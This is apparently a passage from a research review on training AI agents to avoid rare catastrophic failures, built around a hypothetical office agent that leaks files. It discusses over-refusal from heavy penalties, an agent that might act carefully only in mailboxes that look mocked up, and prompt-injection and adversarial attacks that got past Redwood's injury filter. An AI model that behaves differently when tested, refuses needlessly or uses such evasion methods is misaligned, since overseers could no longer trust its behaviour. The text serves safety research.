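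The company could allow for d by lowering the limit on *recorded* leaks to 1 in 2 million, but it would have to know d to do so. By the rule of three, it would also need 6 million episodes without a recorded leak to show that the agent met that limit.

Chittepu and colleagues object to Safe RLHF for a different reason, which is that an average is a poor guide to rare disasters. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, add that very good outputs can offset very bad ones. That is true of a graded harm score, but not of a cost that is 1 for a leak and 0 otherwise, because the average cost is then the leak rate.

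### Training on the worst share of outcomes

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean of the worst α share of outcomes. With α at 1%, it ignores the best 99% of results and averages the rest. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use an equivalent definition that is easier to optimise. For a reward Z,

CVaR = the maximum over η of { η − E[max(η − Z, 0)] / α }

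Here η is a trial threshold, and any shortfall below it is multiplied by 1/α. The best η is the reward that separates the worst α share from the rest.

For the office agent, which completes every task, that threshold is 1. If P is the chance of a noticed leak, CVaR is 1 − 20,000 × P/α, so choosing α = 1% has the same effect as multiplying the penalty by 100. With P at 1 in 200,000, CVaR is −9. The slower agent leaves 15% of its tasks unfinished, so its worst 1% all score 0, which gives it the higher CVaR. CVaR can therefore correct for low detection in principle, but only because the factor of 100 happens to be more than large enough.

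Training has to estimate CVaR from samples. In a batch of 512 outputs, the worst 1% is about five outputs, and training discards the other 507. Zhao and colleagues note that this waste of samples is a central difficulty with CVaR methods. If a leak happens once in 10,000 tasks, only about one batch in 20 contains one, and only about one in 390 contains one that someone noticed. In the other batches, the lowest five outputs are ordinary failures, such as unfinished tasks. If every output in a batch earns 1, none falls below the threshold and the CVaR gradient is zero.

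### Judging an agent by its worst outcome

A worst-case objective depends only on the worst possible outcome. Zhao and colleagues describe it as CVaR with α approaching zero, although in practice such methods often estimate how badly a policy would perform under attack by an adversary.

This objective doesn't reward the agent for leaking less often, because the worst outcome is −19,999 whether it leaks once in ten tasks or once in a billion. Language models also give almost every possible output some probability, so training can't make a leak impossible. Removing the agent's ability to send files would prevent leaks entirely, and so would handing every task to a human, which never scores below 0.6.

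The objectives rank the agents differently, and a run with no noticed leaks upsets all of them:

| Objective | Leaking agent, expected score | Leaking agent, no leak noticed | Agent that checks every recipient | Agent that hands over every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, penalty 20,000 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| Average, penalty 400,000 | −1 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| Task reward, with at most 1 recorded leak in 100,000 | 1 (within limit) | 1 (within limit) | 0.85 | 0.6 |
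| CVaR at 1%, penalty 20,000 | −9 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Worst outcome, penalty 20,000 | −19,999 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

When leaks go undetected, the leaking agent ranks first in every row. CVaR and the worst-case objective widen its lead over the agent that checks recipients, from 0.15 to 1, because they penalize the checking agent for its unfinished tasks. When leaks are detected, both objectives rank an agent that never does any work itself above the checking agent, which is worth 0.85.

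### Results with language models

Chaudhary and colleagues trained language models on whole batches of outputs at first, then gradually narrowed each update to the outputs with the lowest rewards. They started with whole batches because a model trained only on its failures from the start might never learn what a good output looks like.

In one task, GPT-2, an early language model, had to finish film reviews on a positive note. On the most negative openings, ordinary RLHF reached an average sentiment score of −1.16 and the risk-averse version reached −0.44. Each figure is an average of three runs, which varied a good deal. The model also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive reviews, and its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 44.3 to 47.4. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average score on a broader test from 1.57 to 1.76, but also raised perplexity from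 46.3 to 48.6.

A model trained for one value of α can do poorly at another, so Liu and colleagues trained a single model that takes α as an input. Their main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model, and five values of α from 0.1 to 0.9. On a test of harmful answers, where higher scores are safer, they then measured the average of the worst 20%:

| Training | Average score of the worst 20% |
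|---|---|
| Fixed α of 0.9 | 5.57 |
| Fixed α of 0.2 | 8.58 |
| Adjustable α, set to 0.2 (a value not used in training) | 8.54 |

A single adjustable model did almost as well as a model trained for a specific level of risk. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted way to choose α.

These methods improve the worst outputs, but the worst outputs in these experiments were not rare. Even the smallest α, 0.1, covers the worst 10% of outputs, which is a thousand times the rate of the office agent's leaks. An automatic scorer also graded every output, so a failure could go unrecorded only if the scorer was wrong. The experiments support CVaR for failures that are fairly common and easy to score, but the office agent's leaks are rare and seldom detected.

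### What heavy penalties cost in refusals

A system over-refuses when it turns down or hands over work that it should have done. Some caution is correct. At a risk of exactly 1 in 50,000, the agent hands over 50,000 tasks on average to prevent one leak. It breaks even because it gives up 0.4 per task, or 20,000 in total, which equals what it would lose from the leak. Developers make the same trade when they set a strict threshold for a filter, as Ziegler and colleagues did with their injury filter.

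Zhao and colleagues observe that penalising low-reward outputs more heavily usually lowers average performance, and Chittepu and colleagues found something similar. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with Safe RLHF and with several versions of their own method, which compares the whole distribution of harm scores with that of the starting model. One version put all its weight on the worst outcomes, as CVaR does. The model trained with it gave safe answers 97% of the time, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, but a reward model judging helpfulness preferred its answers less often. Its worst outcomes were better than Safe RLHF's, but its average harm score was worse.

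Three other versions, which gave more weight to the worst outcomes without ignoring the rest, gave safe answers about 96% of the time and were about as helpful as Safe RLHF. So extra weight on the worst outcomes seems to reduce helpfulness only when it is concentrated too narrowly on them. The evidence is limited because the model that judged safety was also used in training. Chittepu and colleagues also didn't count refusals, so some of the lost helpfulness may have come from vaguer answers.

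Safety scores alone can't reveal over-refusal, because a refusal usually counts as harmless. The office agent's record has the opposite bias and would make even the right penalty look far too heavy. The company sees every handover but only one leak in twenty, so at the break-even risk it sees a million handovers for each prevented leak that it would have detected.

A penalty can also be too heavy, particularly if the company guesses d. Suppose it assumes that it notices one leak in 200 when it actually notices one in 20. It sets the penalty at 4 million, and the agent hands over any task with a risk above 1 in 500,000. That includes a task with a risk of 1 in 100,000, even though such a task is worth 0.8 if the agent does it and only 0.6 if a human does.

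## Can rare failures be sampled more often and then weighted back?

A heavier penalty does nothing in a run where nobody notices a leak, so the company needs more leaks to learn from. It could produce them in a test, for instance by choosing tasks where leaks are more likely or by altering the model so that it leaks more readily. The leak rate in the test would be far too high, but the company can correct it with importance sampling if it knows how much more likely these changes made each leak.

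Let R(x) be the probability of an episode x in real use, and S(x) its probability in the steered test. Let h(x) be 1 if the episode contains a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is

p = Σ R(x) × h(x) = Σ S(x) × [R(x)/S(x)] × h(x)

The last expression is an average over steered episodes, so the company can run n steered episodes, count each failure as R(x)/S(x) (its importance weight) instead of 1, and divide the total by n. Random audits use a similar correction, based on each case's chance of selection. Human and automated attackers can also produce failures, but S(x) is usually unknown for these, so the company can't weight them back.

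The estimate is right on average if the steered test can produce every failure that can happen in real use, meaning S(x) is above zero for each one.

We assume for now that the company's checker recognises every leak. If the steering makes each leak 100 times as likely, 1 steered episode in 100 contains a leak, and each leak gets a weight of 0.01. In 2,000 steered episodes the company finds about 20 leaks, which gives an estimate of 20 × 0.01/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. Because the number of leaks varies by chance, the estimate has a relative error of about 22%.

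Ordinary testing needs about 200,000 episodes for the same precision, and the number rises quickly as failures become rarer. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) calculate in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* that measuring a failure rate of one in a billion to within 10% takes about 100 billion ordinary samples.

### When the steering misses a kind of leak

Suppose half of the agent's leaks are attached files and half are pasted text. The steering makes attached-file leaks 200 times as likely but never produces a pasted one. The company again finds about 20 leaks in 2,000 episodes, each now with a weight of 0.005, and estimates the leak rate at 1 in 20,000. That is half the true rate and also the agent's break-even rate. The calculated error is still 22%, because it measures only the variation among leaks that the test can produce.

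A steered test that can produce pasted leaks but almost never does is hardly better than one that can't. Suppose pasted leaks occur once in a million steered episodes and once in 20,000 real ones. The estimate is then right on average, but 499 out of 500 tests contain no pasted leak and give about half the true leak rate. In the remaining test, a single pasted leak has a weight of 50 and raises the estimated leak rate to about 1 in 40, which is 250 times the true rate.

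A common warning sign for exploding weights is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size of the leaks found is the number of equally weighted leaks that would be as informative. Twenty leaks of equal weight have an effective sample size of 20. Adding one pasted leak, which has a much larger weight, reduces it to about 1. The warning therefore appears only in the one test that found a pasted leak, and the 499 tests that missed them show no sign of a problem.

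Another check is whether the weights average 1 across all episodes, including clean ones. But if the steering excludes pasted leaks altogether, the expected average is 0.99995, which a test of 2,000 episodes could not distinguish from 1.

As a precaution, the company can leave some episodes unsteered. If it leaves half unsteered and calculates the weights from the mixture, no weight can exceed 2. But 1,000 unsteered episodes have only a 5% chance of containing a pasted leak, so most tests would still produce an estimate of about half the true rate.

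Corso and colleagues use several learned samplers at once, because a single sampler may settle on one type of failure. They tested this on a simulated pendulum, where they could compare the failures found with the true range of failures. The office agent's developers don't know the true range for their system, so they can't make this comparison.

### Learning where an agent fails

To steer a test toward failures, the tester needs some idea of where they occur, which is hard to learn from an agent that almost never fails. In deep reinforcement learning, Uesato and colleagues addressed this by training a neural network to predict the risk of failure from a given starting situation. They trained it on failures by weaker versions of the agent from earlier in its training, because those versions fail much more often.

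To find a failure, they drew a batch of ordinary starting situations, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, they sampled situations in proportion to the square root of the predicted risk and then applied importance weights. Using the square root gives the estimate the smallest error when a situation leads to failure only some of the time.

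They tested both methods on the humanoid that had to stay standing and on a simulated car that had to avoid hitting walls:

| | Simulated car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Median reduction | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
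| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Reduction | 14 times | 34 times |

The search figures are medians over five agents, and the estimates had to be within a factor of three of the truth 95% of the time. The predictor helps much less with estimating the failure rate than with finding one failure, because a search can return to the same weak spot while an estimate has to cover all of them. The speedup was also smaller when the time to train the predictor was included, at 27 times for the car and 61 times for the humanoid.

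The method assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to how its earlier versions failed. Uesato and colleagues also tried simply rerunning the situations in which the agent had failed during training. This found no failures on one humanoid, since an agent can learn to handle those situations and still fail in others.

The office agent could break the assumption more thoroughly. If training removes the attached-file leaks and leaves the pasted ones, a predictor trained on earlier versions will steer the test towards tasks that used to cause attached-file leaks. Running a random test alongside the steered one, as Uesato and colleagues suggest, at most doubles the amount of testing and protects against a useless predictor. But the random test will probably find nothing if the remaining leaks are rare.

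### Rare harmful answers from language models

A language model can give different answers to the same request, so a failure may be rare even when the request is fixed. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to be safe. They compared one answer per request, built by choosing the most likely next word at each step, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

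| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Ten thousand samples per request is too many for routine testing, so the researchers built an unsafe version of each model to sample from. They recorded the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, took the difference between the two averages, and added a multiple of that difference to the model's activity while it wrote. The unsafe version gives harmful answers more often. Each answer's importance weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version that produced it.

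These estimates used 10 to 20 times fewer samples and matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples. For instance, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The comparison left out requests for which ordinary sampling had found no harmful answer, so it doesn't test the method on the rarest failures. For one request, the method put Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer at about 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by ordinary sampling.

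Small changes in wording also had large effects. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia was about one in a million, but it rose to 19% when another model reworded the request. A precise estimate for one request is therefore a poor guide to what will happen when many people ask for the same thing in their own words.

### From a small test to a large deployment

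Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how bad the worst of many future requests will be. They first estimate, for each request in a small test, the probability p that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. In the upper tail, the share of requests that score above ψ roughly follows

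log(share above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n requests, they set the share to 1/n and solve for ψ. A test of 1,000 requests can therefore give a forecast for 100,000, even though no request in the test is as bad as the worst of those 100,000.

Researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes and models, the share was 72%. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

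Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same information. The forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test and assumed that future requests would come from the same distribution as the test requests. An office agent that starts work in a new department, with different files and contacts, would violate that assumption.

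### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Another approach reaches a rare failure through a series of less severe ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, by Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), introduces a method called RareTrap that multiplies the probabilities of the steps:

P(severe) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 given step 1) × … × P(severe given the last step)

In one experiment, RareTrap estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives an answer of at least 20,000 tokens (word fragments). It began with 1,000 random prompts and kept the tenth that produced the longest answers, all of 878 tokens or more. It then made small changes to those prompts to get a new set whose answers also passed 878 tokens, and again kept the top tenth. This raised the threshold to 1,719 tokens, and another round raised it to 8,118. About a third of the answers in the final set reached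 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The process took 3,700 answers. Ordinary sampling would have produced only about one answer of that length in the same number.

The method needs a graded score, such as length, that shows near misses. A leak either happens or doesn't, so the company would have to invent a scale, perhaps based on how sensitive the file was and how close the agent came to sending it. The method can't help with leaks that come from a slip with no visible earlier stage.

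Eshra and colleagues tested only very long and very repetitive answers. Their prompts were strings of tokens generated with the help of a second model, and changing that model shifted some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. They present the results as a way to compare models and warn against reading them as failure rates in real use. Their estimates closely matched those from ordinary sampling in the four cases they checked.

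### Using weighted failures in training

The same weights can correct a training update. With a penalty of 20,000 and a weight of 0.01, each leak in a steered episode subtracts 200. Leaks occur in 1% of these episodes, so the average penalty is still 2 per task, but its standard deviation falls from 200 to about 20. If the checker detects every leak, about 400 steered episodes estimate the average penalty as precisely as 40,000 ordinary ones. The weights, like the penalty, must be applied after any group normalisation.

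Long episodes make the weights harder to control. Corso and colleagues show that if the steering changes the agent's choices, an episode's weight is the product of one ratio for each action. Over 100 steps, a ratio of 1.1 at every step gives a weight of nearly 14,000, while a ratio of 0.9 gives about 0.00003, so a few episodes can dominate the update. Angell and colleagues limit this by letting the unsafe model write only the beginning of an answer and the original model write the rest, since the ratio is 1 wherever the original model is writing.

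The company can also avoid the product by changing the tasks instead of the agent. Suppose most leaks happen when two contacts share a name, which happens in 1 task in 1,000. The company could raise this to 1 task in 10 during training, then weight those tasks by 0.01 and the rest by 1.11. It needs to know how common such tasks are in real use, but they are much easier to count than leaks.

*FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) does something similar with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. The system decides where to run a mobile user's software and whether to keep a backup copy in case a server fails. If failures are too rare in training, ordinary Q-learning may estimate that backups aren't worth their cost.

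Siew and colleagues' simulator makes server failures more common, in proportion to their contribution to the total expected cost. Suppose a server really fails 1% of the time and the simulator raises this to 50%. The reward and estimated future value that follow a failure then get a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and those that follow normal operation get 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. Siew and colleagues prove that the method converges to the best policy for the real failure rate. In their simulations, it reduced the cost of failures compared with ordinary Q-learning.

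Unlike the office agent's developers, they knew the true failure rate, and their failures did not depend on anything the system did. A leak is the agent's own action, so its probability is unknown and changes as the agent learns. The method therefore fits the tasks with duplicate names better than it fits the leaks themselves.

### A learned sampler of bad outputs

Zhao and colleagues train a second language model to produce the outputs that the first should avoid. Their method, RePULSe, was their answer to the problem that standard training stopped making progress once the model rarely swore. The second model, or sampler, aims at the distribution

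σ(y) ∝ π(y) × e^(−βr(y))

where π(y) is the policy's probability of output y, r(y) is its reward, and β controls the emphasis on bad outputs. An output is likely under σ if it has a low reward *and* the policy might really produce it. Each training step then has four parts:

1. The policy produces some outputs, and training updates it in the usual way.
2. The sampler produces other outputs for the same prompts, and each gets a weight proportional to σ(y) divided by the sampler's probability of producing y.
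3. Training lowers the policy's probability of those outputs according to their weights, multiplied by a constant α.
4. Training moves the sampler closer to σ, using an objective that penalises it for leaving out any kind of bad output.

Here the weights correct the samples towards σ rather than their real frequency, so training keeps pushing against bad outputs after they have become rare and the ordinary signal has faded. But α has no fixed relation to the failure cost C, so the company would have to find a suitable value by experiment.

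In the experiment with swearing, RePULSe made bad outputs far less likely than standard methods did, with almost the same average reward. Zhao and colleagues then tested it on models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, using a mixture of ordinary and adversarial prompts. They counted an output as bad if its reward fell below a strict threshold. At low rates of bad outputs, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between those rates and average performance than standard training, even though its policy received only half as many updates because the sampler used half of the outputs that each method was allowed. RePULSe also seemed to resist automated attacks better, but that test used only ten prompts.

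RePULSe's advantage depended on training the policy until it had almost stopped improving. In settings where the policy was still improving quickly, RePULSe did much worse than standard methods given twice as many updates. Zhao and colleagues also expect the sampler to have more trouble with a model that is already well behaved, because it will find few bad outputs to learn from. The office agent is such a model. Because the sampler is a model trained to misbehave, the company would also have to keep it secure.

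### Do class weights change what a large network learns?

Developers often use class weights when they train a classifier, such as a leak filter, on unbalanced data. A class weight makes each rare example count for *more*, usually in inverse proportion to how common its class is. The importance weight of 0.01 instead makes each failure count for less, because the test has made failures too common. In a simple model, a class weight works like a heavier penalty, but in a large network it may have no lasting effect.

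Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected the networks' answers early in training, but the effect faded after many passes through the data. Networks with different weights then agreed on 82% of test images on average, compared with 78% for networks with the same weights but different random starting points, so changing the weights affected the answers no more than changing the starting point did. A language model trained to recognise paraphrases behaved similarly.

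The likely reason is that a large network can classify every training example correctly. A small model has to make some mistakes, and the weights affect which ones, but they have no such role in a network that makes none. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a theoretical account of this. For a linear classifier that can separate the two classes, training with the usual loss eventually finds the boundary with the widest gap between them, and repeating an example 100 times doesn't move that boundary.

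Later work qualifies this in three ways:

- **The loss matters.** Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, blame the usual loss, which shrinks exponentially as the network becomes more confident. With a loss that shrinks more slowly, the weights kept their effect, and accuracy was up to 9% higher than with the usual loss and weights.
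- **The length of training matters.** Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on two digits with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Without weights, it learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 and the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it learned all four at a similar pace, by about step 70. In their simplified model, both versions end up in the same place.
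- **The size of the model matters.** Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, retrained only the last layer of a network, where weights still work but need to be larger than usual.

Stromberg and colleagues give a formula for the right weight, under simplifying assumptions about the data. If u is the rare class's share of the examples and k is the number of inputs to the last layer divided by the number of examples, the weight is

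(1 − u)/u + [(1 − u)/u − 1] × k/(2u − k)

When u and k are both 0.2, the usual weight is 4, but the formula gives 7. If k is more than 2u, no weight can make the two classes equally accurate. For leaks, u is 1 in 10,000, so k must be below 1 in 5,000. With 200,000 labelled episodes, that limits the last layer to fewer than 40 inputs, while modern language models have thousands.

All of these experiments trained classifiers on a fixed set of examples. An agent in reinforcement learning keeps producing new episodes, so the results may not carry over to its policy. They apply more directly to a leak filter that the company trains repeatedly on the same few leaks. Weighting those leaks more heavily may help the filter learn them sooner, but it adds no information about what other leaks look like.

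### If the checker cannot recognise the failure

If the company's checker catches only 5% of leaks, as before, it finds only one of the roughly 20 leaks in the 2,000 steered episodes. With a weight of 0.01, that gives an estimated leak rate of 1 in 200,000, which is pd again. Steering therefore gives the same wrong estimate as ordinary sampling, using a hundredth as many episodes.

A learned sampler can make this worse. An unnoticed pasted leak scores as clean work, so σ gives it no extra probability and the sampler doesn't learn to produce it more often. A failure predictor trained on the checker's verdicts would likewise mark the tasks that cause pasted leaks as safe. Both would concentrate sampling on the leaks the checker already catches.

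Even a few false alarms can also make the estimate much too high. If the checker wrongly flags 1 clean episode in 1,000, it will flag about two of the 1,980 clean episodes in the steered test. Clean episodes have a weight of about 1, so these two add 0.001 to the estimate, ten times the true leak rate. Rereading the few flagged episodes can correct this, but it won't find the leaks that the checker missed.

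Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the language model they used as a judge makes mistakes, and that a capable enough misaligned system could cause harm that such a judge would miss. Steering makes it more practical to use a better judge, since a person can read 2,000 episodes much more carefully than 200,000. If the steering produced every kind of leak and careful readers caught 90% of the leaks, the estimate would be about 90% of the true rate.

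## Can an adversary supply the missing failures?

A steered test gives a failure rate only if the tester knows how much more likely the steering made each failure. A company that just wants failures to train on can drop that condition and use whatever finds them, such as people who invent awkward cases or a second model that learns to trip up the first. Researchers call this adversarial training, and it runs as a loop:

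1. An attacker looks for an input that makes the system fail.
2. A trusted judge examines what the system did and labels it as a failure or not.
3. The system trains on the labelled case.
4. The attacker resumes the search against the updated system.

For the office agent, the attacker could build mock mailboxes and plant a confidential file in each. The company knows what the file contains and who may see it, so a program can check everything the agent sends for the file's text, whether pasted or attached. A few research studies have tested radiologists in a similar way, by inserting known cancers into their work. If the agent leaks in 1 mock task out of 20 and the program detects every leak, 2,000 mock tasks produce about 100 penalties, compared with about one from the 200,000 ordinary episodes.

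### Christiano's game

Early adversarial training mostly protected small image classifiers. *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) proposed a version for agents, in which the attacker can use any situation the agent might meet. A catastrophe here is an event so bad that it must not happen even once.

In the ideal version, the developers run the agent in every possible environment before each real episode and show the results to a judge. Whenever the judge finds a catastrophe, they add that episode to the training data with a reward of −1 and start the search again. Christiano argues that this process must eventually end if the agent is a competent learner. But there are far too many environments to search, so the developers replace the full search with a game in which an adversary plays the part of the environment. The adversary earns +1 if it causes a catastrophe and −1 if it doesn't,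 and the agent starts a real episode only after the adversary has failed many times in a row. The hope is that if a good adversary can't cause a catastrophe, the real world won't either, though Christiano did not think this would work on its own.

The method assumes, as Ziegler and colleagues later did, that a judge can recognise a catastrophe when shown one during training. The judge should blame the agent only for terrible decisions in situations the agent could be expected to handle. Otherwise training would punish the agent for harm that no policy could prevent, such as a leak from a colleague's stolen laptop.

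A person can judge a weak system. A more capable system might do something catastrophic that looks harmless, so Christiano wants the judge to be a team of people and AI that together are more competent than the system being trained. If the judge approves a leak, the agent isn't corrected, and the adversary, like the learned sampler, also gets no reward for producing more leaks of that kind.

### Redwood's injury filter

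In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried the loop on a task that ordinary people could judge. Ziegler and colleagues gave a language model three sentences from a fan-fiction story and had it write the next one. A second model, the filter, scored how likely the new sentence was to introduce a physical injury and blocked it if the score was too high. The researchers defined a catastrophe as a sentence that introduced an injury and got past the filter.

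The first filter learned from labelled snippets, each made up of three story sentences and a continuation. Three rounds of attack then added harder ones:

| Source of training snippets | Number | Labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction, selected to include more injuries | 166,210 | 10% |
| Round 1: contractors write snippets to fool the filter | 1,492 | 46% |
| Round 2: GPT-3, a language model, paraphrases snippets from round 1 | 12,514 | 21% |
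| Round 3: contractors rewrite snippets with a software tool | 4,904 | 62% |

The tool highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements. To compare the rounds fairly, the researchers trained every filter on 166,210 snippets, dropping ordinary ones to make room for the new ones. They then measured how long contractors took, on average, to find a new injurious snippet that the filter would pass:

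| | First filter | Filter after all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The 44-minute figure is the least certain of these, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes. The last filter also caught most of the attacks that had beaten earlier filters. Attacks on the last filter worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so its remaining weaknesses were mostly old ones that training hadn't fixed.

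The filters showed no measurable gain on ordinary stories. The researchers collected 100,033 new snippets without selecting for injuries, and 2,447 of them were injurious. Every filter, including the first, missed only two or three of these. The test was too small to detect a modest improvement or decline, because a filter with half the miss rate would still miss two or more about a quarter of the time, and one with twice the miss rate would miss two or fewer about as often.

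### Why the filters missed so little

The filters missed few failures largely because their threshold was very strict. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and the filters blocked anything above about 0.002, so they also rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets. This barely reduced the quality of the output because the generator could write another sentence. People preferred filtered continuations to unfiltered ones about 49% of the time, where 50% would have meant no loss of quality.

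A leak filter that worked as well as Redwood's would raise the office agent's value from −1 to about 0.9 per task, even if humans had to take over the quarter of safe tasks that it blocked. But Redwood had about 16,600 injurious snippets to train its first filter on before any attacks began, whereas the office agent's company has only one leak on record.

### A harsher assessment

Daniel Ziegler, the paper's lead author, told Filan (2022), in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that the results were "a little bit disappointing" and that the team had hoped for a far lower failure rate. He said they used the miss rate on ordinary stories to represent a system that fails at random and extremely rarely, and the search time to represent one that behaves well until its situation changes in some striking way.

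The following month, Ziegler went further in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, posted under the name dmz (2022). Ziegler wrote that the project had fallen well short of its aim and that Redwood's first announcement had been too positive. After the paper came out, a colleague spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a sentence in which a character plainly dies violently. The filter gave the sentence a 0.1% chance of being injurious, low enough to pass.

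The filter had barely learned from the attacks. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, it would have let through more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites held out of training, although about two-thirds of them were injurious. dmz suspected that much of the measured gain came from the filter recognising signs of the contractors' writing and becoming stricter with it, without getting better at spotting injuries elsewhere. Similarly, if mock mailboxes look different from real ones, the office agent might learn to be careful only in mailboxes that look mocked up.

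Part of the problem was that contractors were told to push the score as low as possible while keeping the sentence injurious. They mostly wrote borderline cases as a result, so the filter never trained on the most blatant ones. The team also updated the filter only once during the last round, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. dmz thought that rewarding blatant failures and retraining after many small batches might have worked better, but called this informed speculation. Given these mistakes, the project is weak evidence for or against adversarial training.

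### Attackers that learn

Redwood relied on people because its attempt to train a language model as the attacker had failed. Recent projects do train one, often to attack agents through prompt injection. The attacker hides an instruction in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to make it do something its user never asked for. Prompt injection suits the loop well because the researchers know which forbidden action the attack is meant to cause, and a program can often check whether the agent took it.

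The attacker and the defender can also train at the same time, so that each adapts to the other. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports that this made models more resistant to three outside attack methods and worked better than training against a fixed attacker.

OpenAI has done this on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) used roughly as much computing power to train an attacker as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its main models. The attacker earned reward for successful attacks that stayed within the rules, and the defenders earned it for resisting those attacks and still finishing their task. OpenAI then used the attacker's output to help train GPT-5.6.

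GPT-5.6 resisted between 50% and 89% of attacks in tests held out of its training, which included the attacker's strongest attacks and all software work. In scenarios from a 2025 public competition, the attacker succeeded less than 4% of the time, and all the attacks that human contestants had written for that competition failed. The paper's largest gain, from 5.2% resistance in the older GPT-5.1 to 95.9% in GPT-5.6 on one type of attack, is less informative because GPT-Red itself generates that type and the two models differ in many other ways.

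He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, give a clearer comparison, because they tested the same models before and after training. The agents trained on one set of tasks and took the test on another, against two attack methods that had played no part in training. Both methods, TAP and GENETIC, use a language model to rewrite an attack again and again, for up to about 250 attempts per task. The figures show how often an attack succeeded:

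| Model | TAP, before | TAP, after | GENETIC, before | GENETIC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5% | 0% | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40% | 2.5% | 70% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50% | 5% | 92.5% | 10% |

These are large drops, but each figure comes from only 40 tasks, so 2.5% is a single success. By the rule of three, the 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7.5%. The attacking model was also small (4 billion parameters), and a stronger one might succeed more often.

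The agents remained about as useful on tasks with no attack, which simpler training did not achieve. When He and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to copy good behaviour on attacked tasks, using attacks from an earlier method, its completion rate on tasks with no attack fell from 40% to 15%. Their own method also scores each word the agent writes. A word scores well if it would be more likely after an instruction to ignore the attack than after an instruction to obey it. These scores show where the agent went wrong, whereas a single score for the whole episode does not distinguish stopping too early from obeying the attacker.

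### When a better attacker trains a worse defender

The number of failures an attacker finds is a poor guide to how useful they are for training a defender. He et al. compared two existing attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on a small Qwen model. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% of the training tasks and PISmith on 69%. They then used reinforcement learning to train one agent on each set of attacks and tested both agents against three unfamiliar attack methods. The most successful of these methods beat the agent trained on RL-Hammer's attacks 27.5% of the time and the agent trained on PISmith's 47.5%. PISmith's attacks produced the worse defender in three of four such comparisons.

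The likely reason is that an attacker rewarded only for success can find one trick that works and reword it thousands of times. He and colleagues instead kept a running list of the strategies their attacker used and gave extra reward for successes that the list didn't explain. With the same reinforcement learning, the figure for the small Qwen model fell to 20%. Their attacker also supplied more examples, though, so variety may not account for the whole improvement.

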